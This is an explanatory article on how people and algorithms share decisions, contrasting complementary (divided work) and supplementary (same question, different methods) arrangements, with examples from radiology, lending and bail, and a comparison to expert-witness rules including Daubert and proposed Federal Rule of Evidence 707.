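# Complementary and supplementary arrangements in decisions made by people and algorithms

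## What does it mean for a person and an algorithm to decide together?

Many decisions now draw on both a person's judgement and an algorithm's output. A radiologist may read a scan that software has also analysed, and a judge setting bail may see a computed risk score. The algorithm may be a short formula that adds up points or a machine-learning model trained on past cases. Either way, someone has to decide how the person and the algorithm will each contribute to the decision. In a complementary arrangement, they handle different cases or different parts of a decision, according to their strengths. In a supplementary arrangement, both assess the same question by different methods, and a person or a rule then combines the two assessments.

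The comparison of statistical with expert prediction goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared how well clinicians and statistical rules forecast from the same data. Meehl favoured the rules, and later reviews agree. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) cites a review of 136 predictions that found clinicians clearly better in fewer than 6% of them. Meehl treated clinicians and rules as rivals, while research on joint decisions examines what happens when both contribute to the decision.

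### Decisions with a checkable outcome

Meehl limited the question to decisions with a few possible answers, known beforehand and often just yes or no, where somebody can later establish which answer was right. The score is an average over many cases. Recht stresses this condition because it means that an inspired call counts for no more than a routine one. Deciding whether a knee scan shows a lesion fits these limits, since a panel of specialists can settle it afterwards, but deciding how a patient should reorganise her life after an illness does not. Most later experiments have kept to similar limits. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and found that about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options.

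A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a "yes" where the truth is "no", such as flagging a healthy knee. A false negative is a "no" where the truth is "yes", such as missing a lesion. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, counts both errors equally, and it can mislead when one answer is rare. If 10 people in 1,000 have a certain cancer, someone who clears all 1,000 is 99% accurate but misses all 10 patients with cancer.

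To find out whether working together helps, a researcher needs to measure, on the same cases, the accuracy of the person alone, the accuracy of the algorithm alone, and their joint accuracy. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when both contribute.

### Who advises and who decides

In most experiments, the algorithm offers an answer, and the person weighs it and makes the final decision. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. The roles can also be reversed, as when a clinician records observations of a patient and a formula uses them to make the final prediction.

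The timing of the algorithm's advice varies. In the two-step version, the person answers first, then sees the algorithm's answer and may revise. In the one-step version, the advice is on the screen from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people use such advice. Twenty used the two-step version and four used the one-step version, so some used both. The two-step version is popular because the first answer is an independent judgement, meaning one recorded before seeing the other party's answer, and without it nobody can tell whether the advice changed anything.

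### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A person over-relies on an algorithm when they accept its wrong answer although their own would have been right, and under-relies on it when they reject its right answer in favor of their own wrong one. Both terms describe behavior, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, and people's behavior can differ from how much they trust the system. A doctor may distrust a program and still follow it at the end of a long shift because it saves time.

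A study of knee scans shows how the two errors look in practice. Twelve radiologists classified the scans, then saw the output of a simulated AI system, then gave a final answer. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sorted the answers by who was right at each stage. In 507 cases one party was right at first and the other wrong, and the radiologist ended by siding with one of them:

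| Radiologist's first answer | System's answer | Final answer | Name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the algorithm | 46 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 238 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 202 |

The radiologists kept their first answer in 440 of the 507 disagreements. They therefore rejected nearly all of the bad advice, but also most of the good advice.

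Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used a broader definition, under which any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice is over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. By that count, over-reliance in the knee study rises from 21 cases to 103, because it includes 82 cases in which the radiologist had made the same mistake before seeing the system's answer. In those cases, the advice failed to correct the mistake but did not cause it. The narrower definition leaves them out and so comes closer to measuring the effect of the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses the narrower definition, but calls under-reliance "incorrect self-reliance". A reader who compares rates of over-reliance from two studies should first check which definition each one used.

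### "Complementary" as a result and as an arrangement

The word "complementary" is the main source of confusion in this literature. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used "complementary performance" to describe a team that is more accurate than either the person or the algorithm alone. Most later researchers have used the word for that result. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, call it complementary team performance, while Vaccaro and colleagues and Campagner and colleagues call it synergy. But a complementary arrangement is a way of organising the work, and it may turn out well or badly.

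Suppose a hospital sends half its scans to software and half to radiologists. This is a complementary arrangement. If the hospital splits the scans badly, it will make more errors than the software would have made on all of them, so it does not achieve complementary team performance. A second hospital has both the software and a radiologist read every scan, and its final decisions are better than either would have made alone. This hospital achieves complementary team performance with a supplementary arrangement, which is possible because "complementary team performance" refers to the quality of the decisions, not to how the work is divided.

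Some researchers draw this distinction in their own terms. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) separates "across-instance" complementarity, where different cases go to different deciders, from "within-instance" complementarity, where both contribute to the same case. Hemmer and colleagues similarly separate the gain from following the more accurate member in each case from the gain that appears only when the joint answer is better than both individual ones. There is little room for the second gain on a yes-or-no question, because when two parties disagree, one of them already has the right answer. There is much more room when the answer is a number, such as a house price. If the person estimates $300,000 and the algorithm estimates $360,000, and the house sells for $330,000, the average of their estimates is right even though both estimates were wrong.

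### Better than the person, or better than both

A team can improve on the unaided person and still fall short of complementary team performance. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases, the person alone is right in 70 and the algorithm alone in 80. Both are right in 60 cases, only the algorithm in 20, only the person in 10, and neither in 10. The person sees the algorithm's answer and makes the final decision, keeping their own answer whenever the two agree. The number of correct final decisions therefore depends on how the person handles the 30 cases in which they disagree. The table gives this number for two people who differ only in how they handle those cases.

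| | Cases | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the algorithm right | 20 | 11 | 16 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 84 |

The first person reached 76% accuracy with the algorithm's help, 6 points higher than without it. A study that compared only people with and without help would report a success, but the algorithm alone would have scored 80%. The first person corrected five of its errors and overrode nine of its right answers, a net loss of four. The second person corrected eight errors and overrode four right answers, reaching 84%. Campagner and colleagues prove more generally that when the algorithm is more accurate than the person and agreed answers stand, the team beats both members if and only if the person's successful overrides outnumber the mistaken ones.

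A complementary arrangement could reach the same 84%. A deferral rule, which sends each case either to the algorithm or to the person, would do so if it sent the algorithm 16 of the 20 cases that only the algorithm gets right, and sent the person 8 of the 10 that only the person gets right. A rule that sorted the cases as poorly as the first person did would reach 76%.

The total could not exceed 90% however the disagreements were handled, because both parties are wrong in ten cases. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish two reasons a team can fail to beat its better member. The person may use the advice badly, as in the first column of results, or there may be nothing to gain from combining their judgments. If the person had been right only in cases where the algorithm was also right, the total would have been at most 80%, even with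 perfect use of the advice.

Real experiments produce both patterns. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one in which the researchers changed only the task, keeping the screen layout, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Help from the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds. Although the gain was larger on the reviews, participants would have done better on that task by leaving it to the AI.

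Steyvers and Kumar consider the comparison with the unaided person a weak test because, when the algorithm is more accurate, a person can pass by accepting every answer it gives. It is then hard to see what the person contributes. The test is still useful where law or ethics requires a human decision, since the algorithm cannot act alone and the practical question is whether people decide better with its help. It becomes misleading when readers assume that a study that passes it has also passed the stronger test, in which the team must outperform the algorithm alone. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which explanations from an AI system had raised the team's accuracy, and found that in nearly all of them the system alone would have been more accurate still. In one, on predicting people's income bracket, accuracy was 65% for people, 75% for the system and 73% for the team.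 Many experiments do not report how the algorithm performs alone. The newest review, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 results that compared people with and without AI, and only 171 of them included a measurement of the AI alone.

### Criticism of the measure

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, accept the definition of complementary team performance but doubt that it can serve as the standard for a good team. In their formal version, the measure equals 1 if the team's error on a set of cases is smaller than its better member's error, and 0 otherwise. One of their objections is that the concept has little theory behind it. The others are more directly relevant to how the measure should be used.

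One objection to measuring team performance is that the measure is available only after the outcome, so a doctor reading a scan cannot use the measure to decide whether to follow the software. As Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge, the same is true of the accuracy of any blood test, so the objection is not specific to this measure. They add that team performance is harder to track than ordinary accuracy because a hospital has to record the doctor's judgment, the software's output, how the two led to a decision, and how the case turned out.

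The measure also covers only accuracy, and only relative to the team's members. A team that is right 56% of the time passes if its members are right 52% and 54% of the time, though few patients would want a team with that accuracy. A gain across all patients can hide a loss for one group, and the measure doesn't assess whether the procedure is fair or whether anyone can be held accountable for it.

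Finally, a score of 1 or 0 leaves out the size of the gain and what it cost. For this gap Ferrario and colleagues offer a repair. They take the better member's error minus the team's error as the gross gain, and subtract the cost of working together, multiplied by a factor λ that converts cost into error:

net gain = (error of the better member − error of the team) − λ × cost

The second person in the example above made 16 errors in 100 cases where the algorithm alone would have made 20, a gross gain of four. If each case took two extra minutes, the hospital spent 200 minutes to avoid four errors, or 50 minutes per error. The hospital should keep the arrangement if it is willing to spend an hour to avoid one error, but not if its limit is half an hour. The formula doesn't determine λ, so each institution has to choose its own value, and Ferrario and colleagues ask that it publish and defend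 the choice.

Their larger proposal is to treat past team gains as evidence of reliability. They start from reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Here the process consists of the doctor, the software and the rules for consulting it. If a clinic's records show that its dermatologists and their software have repeatedly done better together than either did alone, a patient who cannot check the diagnosis herself has a reason to accept it. That reason is not conclusive, and it weakens when the clinic updates the software or the staff changes. Team gains are also not necessary for reliability, since no team can improve on an algorithm that never errs. The proposal partly answers the objection about hindsight. A track record can justify confidence in a clinic's procedure, but it does not show the doctor which answer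 to prefer when she and the software disagree about a particular scan.

For some institutions, trying to make a team perform better than its better member may not be worth the effort. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a speaker-recognition program compare the voices in robbery calls with those of suspects. Both are accurate and they usually agree, so working together adds little. Each extra round of comparison takes up the time of a scarce expert, who must also document it well enough to withstand cross-examination, while the backlog of cases grows. Ferrario and colleagues would have the laboratory secure its reliability through peer review, proficiency tests and strict limits on which recordings the program may handle, and welcome a team gain where it takes little extra work.

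## How do complementary and supplementary arrangements differ?

Complementary and supplementary arrangements differ in which questions each party answers. When an examiner and a program in a forensic laboratory both judge whether the same voices match, the arrangement is supplementary. The laboratory could make it complementary by giving the clear recordings to the program and the noisy ones to the examiner.

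### Definitions

Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with a loan officer and a computer program. It could share the work between them in these ways:

- In a complementary arrangement that divides the cases, the program decides on applications for less than $10,000 and the officer decides on the rest.
- In a complementary arrangement that divides each decision into parts, the program estimates whether the applicant will repay, and the officer checks whether the documents are genuine. The bank lends only if both results are satisfactory.
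- In a supplementary arrangement, the program and the officer each estimate whether the applicant will repay. The bank averages the two estimates, or the officer weighs the program's estimate against her own.

To make the definitions exact, let h be the person's answer and a the algorithm's. The number after each letter gives the question. At the bank, question 1 is whether the applicant will repay, and question 2 is whether the documents are genuine.

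| Arrangement | What determines the decision in each case |
|---|---|
| Complementary, by cases | Either h1 or a1, depending on the case |
| Complementary, by parts | h2 and a1 together |
| Supplementary | h1 and a1 together |

The last two rows differ only in the question that the officer answers. Under both, a program's output and an officer's report arrive on one desk, so a visitor would have to read the report to tell which arrangement the bank uses.

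When a bank divides the cases, each final answer comes from one party. A supplementary arrangement can produce an answer that neither party gave at first, as in the earlier example of averaging two house-price estimates. Ferrario and colleagues point out that this can also happen when the parties choose among more than two categories. For example, a doctor may suspect eczema while a program's output is psoriasis. The disagreement leads the doctor to re-examine the patient, and she finds a fungal infection.

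### Tests for telling them apart

The most useful way to tell the two arrangements apart is to check whether both parties answer the same question. They do if the same event would prove both wrong. For example, if a loan officer and a program both predict that an applicant will repay, a default proves both wrong. An officer who only checked the applicant's documents was answering a different question, because a default would not show that the officer had made a mistake.

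Two different questions can look the same. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* gives the example of a program that hospitals used to predict patients' need for care. The program actually predicted what patients would cost, because the available data contained costs. This substitution contributed to worse care decisions for Black patients than for white patients. A doctor who assessed need alongside the program would be answering a different question, though this might look like a second opinion. For a patient who needed treatment but would cost little, the doctor's answer could be "high" and the program's "low", and both could be right, which would be impossible if the two were answering the same question.

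It also helps to ask whether each party could answer the question alone. In a supplementary arrangement, both can. The bank's program cannot check a passport, so an arrangement that relies on the officer for that part is complementary. An arrangement may still be complementary when both parties could answer alone, because they may divide cases that either could handle. The loan officer could assess the small loans too, but the bank does not ask her to.

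*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes how to train an algorithm for a division of this kind. The training aims for good results on some cases, even if results on others are worse, so that the algorithm's strengths complement the person's. A routing rule then sends each case to whichever of the two is likely to do better, and it can account for the cost of the person's time. The algorithm can still produce an answer for every case, but its designers did not intend people to use them all.

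The last test is to imagine that one party leaves and the other carries on as before. In a complementary arrangement, some of the work goes undone. If the officer leaves, the larger applications pile up, or nobody checks the documents. In a supplementary arrangement, every application still gets an estimate of repayment, but the bank loses its second line of evidence and can no longer use disagreements between the two parties as a sign that an estimate may be wrong.

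This test needs care where one party has the final say. If the bank requires the officer's signature on every loan, no loan can be made without her, even though the program has already estimated repayment. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe such a person as "in the loop" and compare her action to a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without it. A person "on the loop" is more like a switch, because the system produces decisions by default and she can step in to stop or change them. Two neighbouring levels on an older scale of automation show the difference. At one level the computer acts if a person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.

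Gates and switches are kinds of power over the outcome, and a person can hold either kind in either arrangement. The test is therefore whether the question still has an answer without the signature.

### Where differences in skill and method come from

If a person and an algorithm always gave the same answers, neither arrangement could improve accuracy. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* traces the differences between people and algorithms to four elements of a decision: how each defines the task, what information it takes in, how it processes that information, and what output it produces.

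Differences in information are the easiest to see. A doctor can look at the patient, and a judge can watch how a defendant behaves in court, while a model has only what somebody recorded. Past experience also differs. A model may learn from the decisions of a vast number of people, but it has the same limited set of details about each case. A person usually learns the job from her own cases and those of a few colleagues, and she also draws on what she has learned outside work.

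People and models also process information differently. People reason from beliefs about cause and effect, so they can learn from one or two examples, but they can also see causes where there are none. Models rely on statistical patterns and generally need many examples. They are better than people at detecting small differences between numbers, but they often do badly when new cases no longer resemble the old ones. Both have biases, and in some settings these differ enough that each can compensate for the other's.

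Differences in how the parties define the task can also make averaging their recommendations less useful. A banker may want to keep a good relationship with a client, while the bank's model only minimises its average error in predicting default. If both recommend whether to lend, their recommendations reflect somewhat different aims, and the average may serve neither. The bank would do better to have both estimate the probability of default and leave the client relationship to the banker.

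Differences in information and processing can support either arrangement, but each arrangement requires something different from the designer. To divide the work, the bank has to know beforehand which party is better at which cases or parts. It can collect two answers to every question without knowing this, but it then pays for both and still needs a sensible way to combine them.

An experiment can also accidentally remove the differences between people and models. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* criticises studies that gave untrained participants tasks requiring expert knowledge, or that kept people from having any information the model lacked. A disappointing result from such a study is weak evidence of how a trained person with her own sources of information would perform.

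### Where the words come from

The contrast between the two arrangements comes from research on the control problem, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop checking it properly. The problem predates machine learning, and an early account of it is Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which Baum and Laux call seminal. Bainbridge observed that automation changes the human job instead of abolishing it, and that the remaining work can be harder because the person gets less practice.

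A complementary arrangement, one proposed remedy, divides the parts of a decision between a person and a machine. If a decision has four parts and the machine is far better than people at the fourth, the person handles the first three and leaves the fourth to the machine. She then has real work to do instead of monitoring the machine. In the strictest version, she cannot change the machine's output and may not even see it. This only makes sense if the machine hardly ever errs, because nobody will catch its mistakes. Such a machine is easier to find when its part of the decision is small. For example, software that reliably checks passports is a more realistic aim than software that runs a border.

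If the machine is useful but clearly fallible, the person must also work on the fourth part, with the machine's help. The person and the machine then address the same question by different methods. This arrangement was named "supplementary coupling" in 2019 and compared to an expert witness assisting a judge. The argument for accepting a fallible machine is that it may have information or methods the person lacks, and that people stay more alert when they know a system makes mistakes. The danger is that, as the machine improves, people may stop checking it before it is good enough to work unchecked.

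Most of the evidence for this loss of attention comes from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial control, where people watch machines for long periods in which little happens. This evidence may not apply to someone who has to judge every case. The radiologists in the knee-scan study, who had to record their own answers first, erred mainly by ignoring good advice.

Neither "supplementary" nor "supplementarity" is a settled term for this arrangement, and many researchers use "complementary" for both arrangements. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* uses it for a division of cases, while *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses it for people and AI models that judge the same items. In the latter study, committees of three people were 62.5% accurate and a model was 65.3% accurate, but they often erred on different items. The correlation between their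 errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two AI models, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both err on exactly the same items. According to the study, human judgements added more "complementary" information than a second model did. In the terms used here, this is evidence about a supplementary arrangement.

Organisational psychologists had earlier used the words "complementary" and "supplementary" to describe how well people suit their workplaces. *Complementary and Supplementary Fit* (Cable and Edwards, 2004) takes the terms from a 1987 article by Muchinsky and Monahan. Complementary fit means that one side supplies what the other wants, as when a firm without an accountant hires one. This is fairly close to a complementary arrangement.

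Supplementary fit means that the two sides are alike. A firm might hire someone whose skills its staff already have, or an employee might share the firm's values. Cable and Edwards surveyed 963 employees of four water agencies and found that both complementary and supplementary fit helped to predict their attitudes to work. But a supplementary arrangement has nothing like the comfort employees feel with an employer who shares their values. The second assessment is useful because its method differs from the first, so a program that reproduced the officer's reasoning exactly would add nothing to her estimate.

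### Related classifications

Organisation design, the study of how organisations divide work and combine the results, uses two distinctions to describe a shared decision. The first is whether the parties do different tasks or the same one. The second is whether both outputs go into the decision directly or one party works from the other's output. The table applies these distinctions to an investment fund choosing shares.

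| | One party works from the other's output | Both outputs go into the decision directly |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | The program cuts a list of 3,000 shares to 50, and an analyst chooses among them | The program forecasts sales, the analyst assesses the managers, and a formula combines the results |
| Same task | The program rates a share, and the analyst sees the rating before she gives the final one | The program and the analyst each rate a share, and the fund averages the ratings |

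The upper row contains complementary arrangements and the lower row supplementary ones. Either kind can run in sequence or side by side, so readers can't tell which arrangement a fund has from a flow chart showing that the program goes first.

Doing the same task twice makes more sense for decisions than for most physical goods. A fund can average two estimates of a share's value so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but nobody can average two tables into a better one. In *Human-AI Ensembles*, Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) use "ensemble", a term from machine learning, for several decision-makers who solve the same problem. They describe it as a division of labour without specialisation, and argue that it can be useful even when neither the person nor the algorithm is clearly more accurate. Their term is the closest equivalent of "supplementary arrangement".

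Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, present a scale of how much an algorithm influences a forensic conclusion. They wrote it for fields such as fingerprint comparison, where many examiners resisted algorithms partly because they saw the matter as a choice between human and machine. The scale has six levels, from no algorithmic influence at level 0 to complete influence at level 5. Up to level 2, the examiner's opinion is the main basis for the conclusion, and any algorithm is a "supplemental" check made after the examiner has formed that opinion. From level 3, the algorithm is the main basis, and the examiner's influence shrinks as the level rises.

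"Supplemental" here refers to how much weight the algorithm's result carries and when it is used. A laboratory can have a supplementary arrangement at either level 2 or level 3, provided that the examiner and the algorithm both assess whether the prints match. Moving from level 2 to level 3 would change whose answer prevails when they disagree. At levels 0 and 5 only one party contributes, so there is no joint decision to classify.

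Baum and Laux use "complementary" more broadly. They call a person and a system complementary when the two work side by side and each forms its own judgement, whether they split the tasks or pool their answers. The opposite is "hybrid", where the system is part of the person's own thinking, as when a surgeon's view of the patient includes a computer-generated overlay marking tissue types and danger zones. Their test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means, which the surgeon could not have done without the overlay.

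This question usefully adds to the tests above because it can reveal when a second opinion has lost some of its value. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, she has come to see danger the way the system's models represent it, and she draws on that understanding even when she overrides an alert. The hospital formally has two assessments of each patient, but the clinician may miss some of the same cases as the system. Baum and Laux accept that such dependence is a matter of degree and leave open how to measure it.

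### Four cases

A 2018 plan by New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidents, is a clear example of document sorting with escalation. The corporation receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, and it planned to let software approve the simple ones. The software would first check that a claim was complete, then look for words that placed it in a known category, such as a fall or a rugby accident. A statistical model built on 12 million earlier claims would then calculate the probability that the claim deserved approval. The software would immediately approve claims above a set probability, then score the others for complexity and approve the simplest of those too. It would send the rest to staff and could not decline a claim itself.

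This is a complementary arrangement that divides the cases. Staff could decide every claim, as they had before, but under the plan only one party decides each claim. The software processes the difficult claims before staff receive them but does not decide whether to pay them, so without the staff those claims would go undecided.

A risk score shown to a judge is harder to classify. A program estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and the judge decides whether to grant parole. Baum and Laux call this complementary, since the judge's reasoning remains separate from the program's. By the tests above, the arrangement is supplementary for assessing risk, because the judge forms a view from the file and the hearing, and the score adds an estimate drawn from other people's cases. The program produces no answer on whether to grant parole, because the judge must also apply the law and decide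 how much risk is acceptable.

The judge might in time stop estimating the risk herself, accept the score and concentrate on the legal questions. The court would then have a complementary arrangement that divides the decision into parts, although nobody chose it. Risk scores are wrong too often for such an arrangement, which requires a machine that is rarely wrong.

An independent second reading of a scan is supplementary by every test. The radiologist and the software examine the same image for the same disease, either could report on it alone, and if one were removed the hospital would still have a complete reading. If the radiologist saw the software's marks before she looked at the image, her reading would no longer be independent, but the arrangement would still be supplementary because she would be answering the same question.

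Border control can change from a complementary to a supplementary arrangement partway through. Suppose an automatic gate compares each traveller's face with the passport photograph. If they match, the traveller walks on to a customs officer, who checks the luggage. This arrangement is complementary because the gate and the officer handle different parts of the decision to admit the traveller. If the gate finds no match, the arrangement becomes supplementary, because an immigration officer then repeats the gate's comparison of the face and the photograph herself.

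The arrangement depends on what the officer does with the gate's result. If she ignores it and decides from what she sees, the gate has only sorted the travellers, and the border agency has divided the cases between machine and officer. If she treats the mismatch as grounds for suspicion and weighs it against her own impression, the arrangement is supplementary for the travellers who reach her. To find out which arrangement it has, an agency would need to check her instructions and how she follows them.

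## What does the comparison with an expert witness show?

A court that hears an expert has much the same task as the immigration officer who weighs the mismatch reported by the gate against her own impression. Both have evidence of their own and must decide how far a result from someone else's method should change their view. Courts had rules for this long before they used computers, and those rules help to check how well the comparison fits.

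### From testimony to verdict

Suppose a court has to decide whether a man broke into a house, and much depends on whether he left a fingermark on the window frame. The court can assess some of the evidence on that question itself, such as a neighbour's description of the person she saw and the man's claim that he was in another town. But neither the judge nor the jury can compare fingermarks, so an examiner does it and testifies that the similarities support the view that the man left the mark. The court weighs this testimony with the neighbour's account and the alibi, and then decides without giving the examiner a vote.

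Each step has a counterpart in a decision made with an algorithm's help:

| In court | With an algorithm |
|---|---|
| The court must answer a question of fact | The decision-maker must answer a question that has a right answer |
| The expert applies a method the court lacks | The algorithm computes an estimate from data on earlier cases |
| The expert testifies | The decision-maker receives the output |
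| The court weighs the testimony with other evidence | The decision-maker weighs the output with her own assessment |
| The court gives the verdict | The decision-maker makes the final decision |

In *Decisionalizing the problem of reliance on expert and machine evidence*, Biedermann and Lau treat the two columns as one problem. They use "expert output" for conclusions from people, machines and people assisted by machines. Their examples range from a fingerprint report to a risk score for reoffending, and in all of them the recipient cannot or will not repeat the work.

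Whether the arrangement is complementary or supplementary depends on the question. Only the examiner can say how similar the ridges are, so the arrangement is complementary on that question. But the court has its own evidence on whether the man left the mark, because a good alibi makes that less likely however similar the ridges look. The court and the examiner use different methods to answer that second question, so there the arrangement is supplementary. If a chemist testifies that a powder is cocaine and the court has no other evidence about the powder, the court has left that part of the case to the chemist, and the arrangement is complementary. The comparison with an expert witness therefore fits a supplementary arrangement only when the decision-maker has some evidence of her own on the question the algorithm addresses.

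### A judge, a hearing and a score

Flight risk is the risk that a defendant released before trial will fail to come to court. Suppose a judge has to assess it for a woman charged with theft. Her file contains a missed court date from two years ago and another pending charge. At the hearing, the judge learns that she was in hospital on the day she missed court, and that she now lives with a sister who has promised to drive her there. The judge puts the chance that she will fail to appear at 20%.

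The court also has a program that calculates a score from missed court dates, pending charges and past convictions. It rates the woman "high". Suppose that, in past cases, the program gave this rating to 60% of the defendants who later missed court and 20% of those who appeared. Of 100 defendants to whom the judge would give a 20% chance of missing court, 20 would miss it, and the program would rate 12 of them high. The other 80 would appear, and the program would rate 16 of them high. Of the 28 defendants rated high, 12 would miss court, so the judge should raise the estimate from 20% to 12 in 28, or 43%.

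The score is based on thousands of outcomes, far more than any judge could remember, and it gives a missed court date the same weight every time. It leaves out anything nobody entered as data, including the hospital stay and the sister. The judge knows about both, but she has no record of how many defendants with helpful sisters returned to court, and she may read too much into a confident manner.

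The 43% figure depends on the assumption that the program's past hit rates apply to this woman. The judge has reason to doubt this, because the rating is high partly due to a missed date that the judge has already discounted. The judge also has to avoid counting the pending charge twice, once from the file and once through the score.

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court, so neither the judge's experience nor the program's data covers the people whom earlier judges thought most likely to flee.

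### Screening the method

US courts don't let every expert testify. For much of the twentieth century, many of them asked whether the expert's field generally accepted the method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court rejected that as the sole test for federal courts and told judges to examine the reasoning and methods behind the testimony. It suggested five factors, which a court could apply to the flight-risk program as follows:

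| Daubert factor | Applied to the program |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Analysts can run it on old cases whose outcomes they know |
| Have other specialists reviewed it? | Only if the developer has disclosed enough |
| What is its error rate? | Tests supply one, though perhaps for a different population |
| Do standards control its use? | The formula is fixed, but clerks may enter data inconsistently |
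| Does the field accept it? | Specialists may accept the statistical technique and still doubt this program |

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

A program can undergo this kind of screening, in one way more easily than a person can, because an analyst can run it on 10,000 old cases overnight, which no fingerprint examiner could manage in a year. Grimm, Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence*, stress that a court should examine a program's validity, which is how accurately it measures or predicts what it was designed to, and its reliability, which is how consistently it gives accurate results in similar circumstances. They also warn of "function creep",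 the use of a program for something other than its original purpose. For example, a score designed to predict missed court dates may be a poor guide to whether someone will commit a violent crime.

However, the example of the bail judge shows a weakness in the comparison. Federal Rule of Evidence 1101 exempts bail hearings, sentencing and probation decisions from most of the evidence rules, including Rule 702, and courts are most likely to use risk scores in these proceedings. A judge may therefore treat a score as expert testimony even though no court has screened it as such. Some other body, such as the agency that buys the program, would have to screen it beforehand.

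### Cross-examination and opposing experts

After screening, the opposing lawyer can ask an examiner how many points of similarity she found, whether she knew that the police already had a suspect, and whether she has ever been wrong. A program cannot answer such questions. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes how the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules would make up for this. The opponent could undermine the output with data, their own expert, or earlier outputs that contradict it. The judge could also warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

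Someone with access to a program can also test it by changing one fact and running it again, which hardly works on people. The woman's lawyer could delete the missed court date and rerun the score. If the rating falls from high to low, the judge learns that it depended on a day the woman spent in hospital. A human expert asked the same hypothetical question can only guess how she would have judged the case, and she has a reputation to protect. But rerunning the program won't reveal why its designers decided not to record the reasons for missed dates. The lawyer would have to question one of them.

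All this requires access to the system, which a developer may refuse. Under the committee's draft guidance, courts should consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can use the system, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

Courts also hear opposing experts, who may expose weaknesses that one expert would not volunteer. The equivalent would be a second program from another developer, or a statistician who criticises the first program. Either costs money, and according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, commentators on the committee's proposal feared that the need for costly technical experts would favour the richer party. In a ten-minute bail hearing, the defence is unlikely to have any expert, so the judge receives the program's output with nobody there to contest it.

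### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who uses an AI system to reach her opinion, but does not clearly cover AI output presented in court without an expert. For example, a police officer might report a facial-recognition match without knowing how the system works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

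The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. If a court would have applied Rule 702 to a conclusion from a human witness, a party offering the same conclusion as machine output would have to meet the same four requirements. The committee published a first version in August 2025. Furman reports that the committee received 59 written comments, of which 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it subject to revisions and 27 opposed it. Many critics found the term "machine-generated evidence" too broad.

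In May 2026, the committee discussed a revised version that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee also considered two stricter drafts. One always required an expert to establish reliability, and the other also required an expert at the trial, where the other side could cross-examine them. Members preferred the more flexible draft.

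The Justice Department's representative and a federal defender disagreed about whether courts need the rule yet. The representative told the committee that the problem had not arisen in court, while the defender replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that merely copies a phone's contents from one that analyses them to infer relationships between people, which would otherwise require an expert.

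There is also a dispute about whether the same standard should apply to algorithms and people. Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) criticised the draft for using the vocabulary of human witnesses and leaving each reader to translate it into terms that suit models. The critics wanted separate standards for machine opinions. The committee's practical objection is that if an expert presented a program's result, the court would have to apply one standard to the program and another to the expert.

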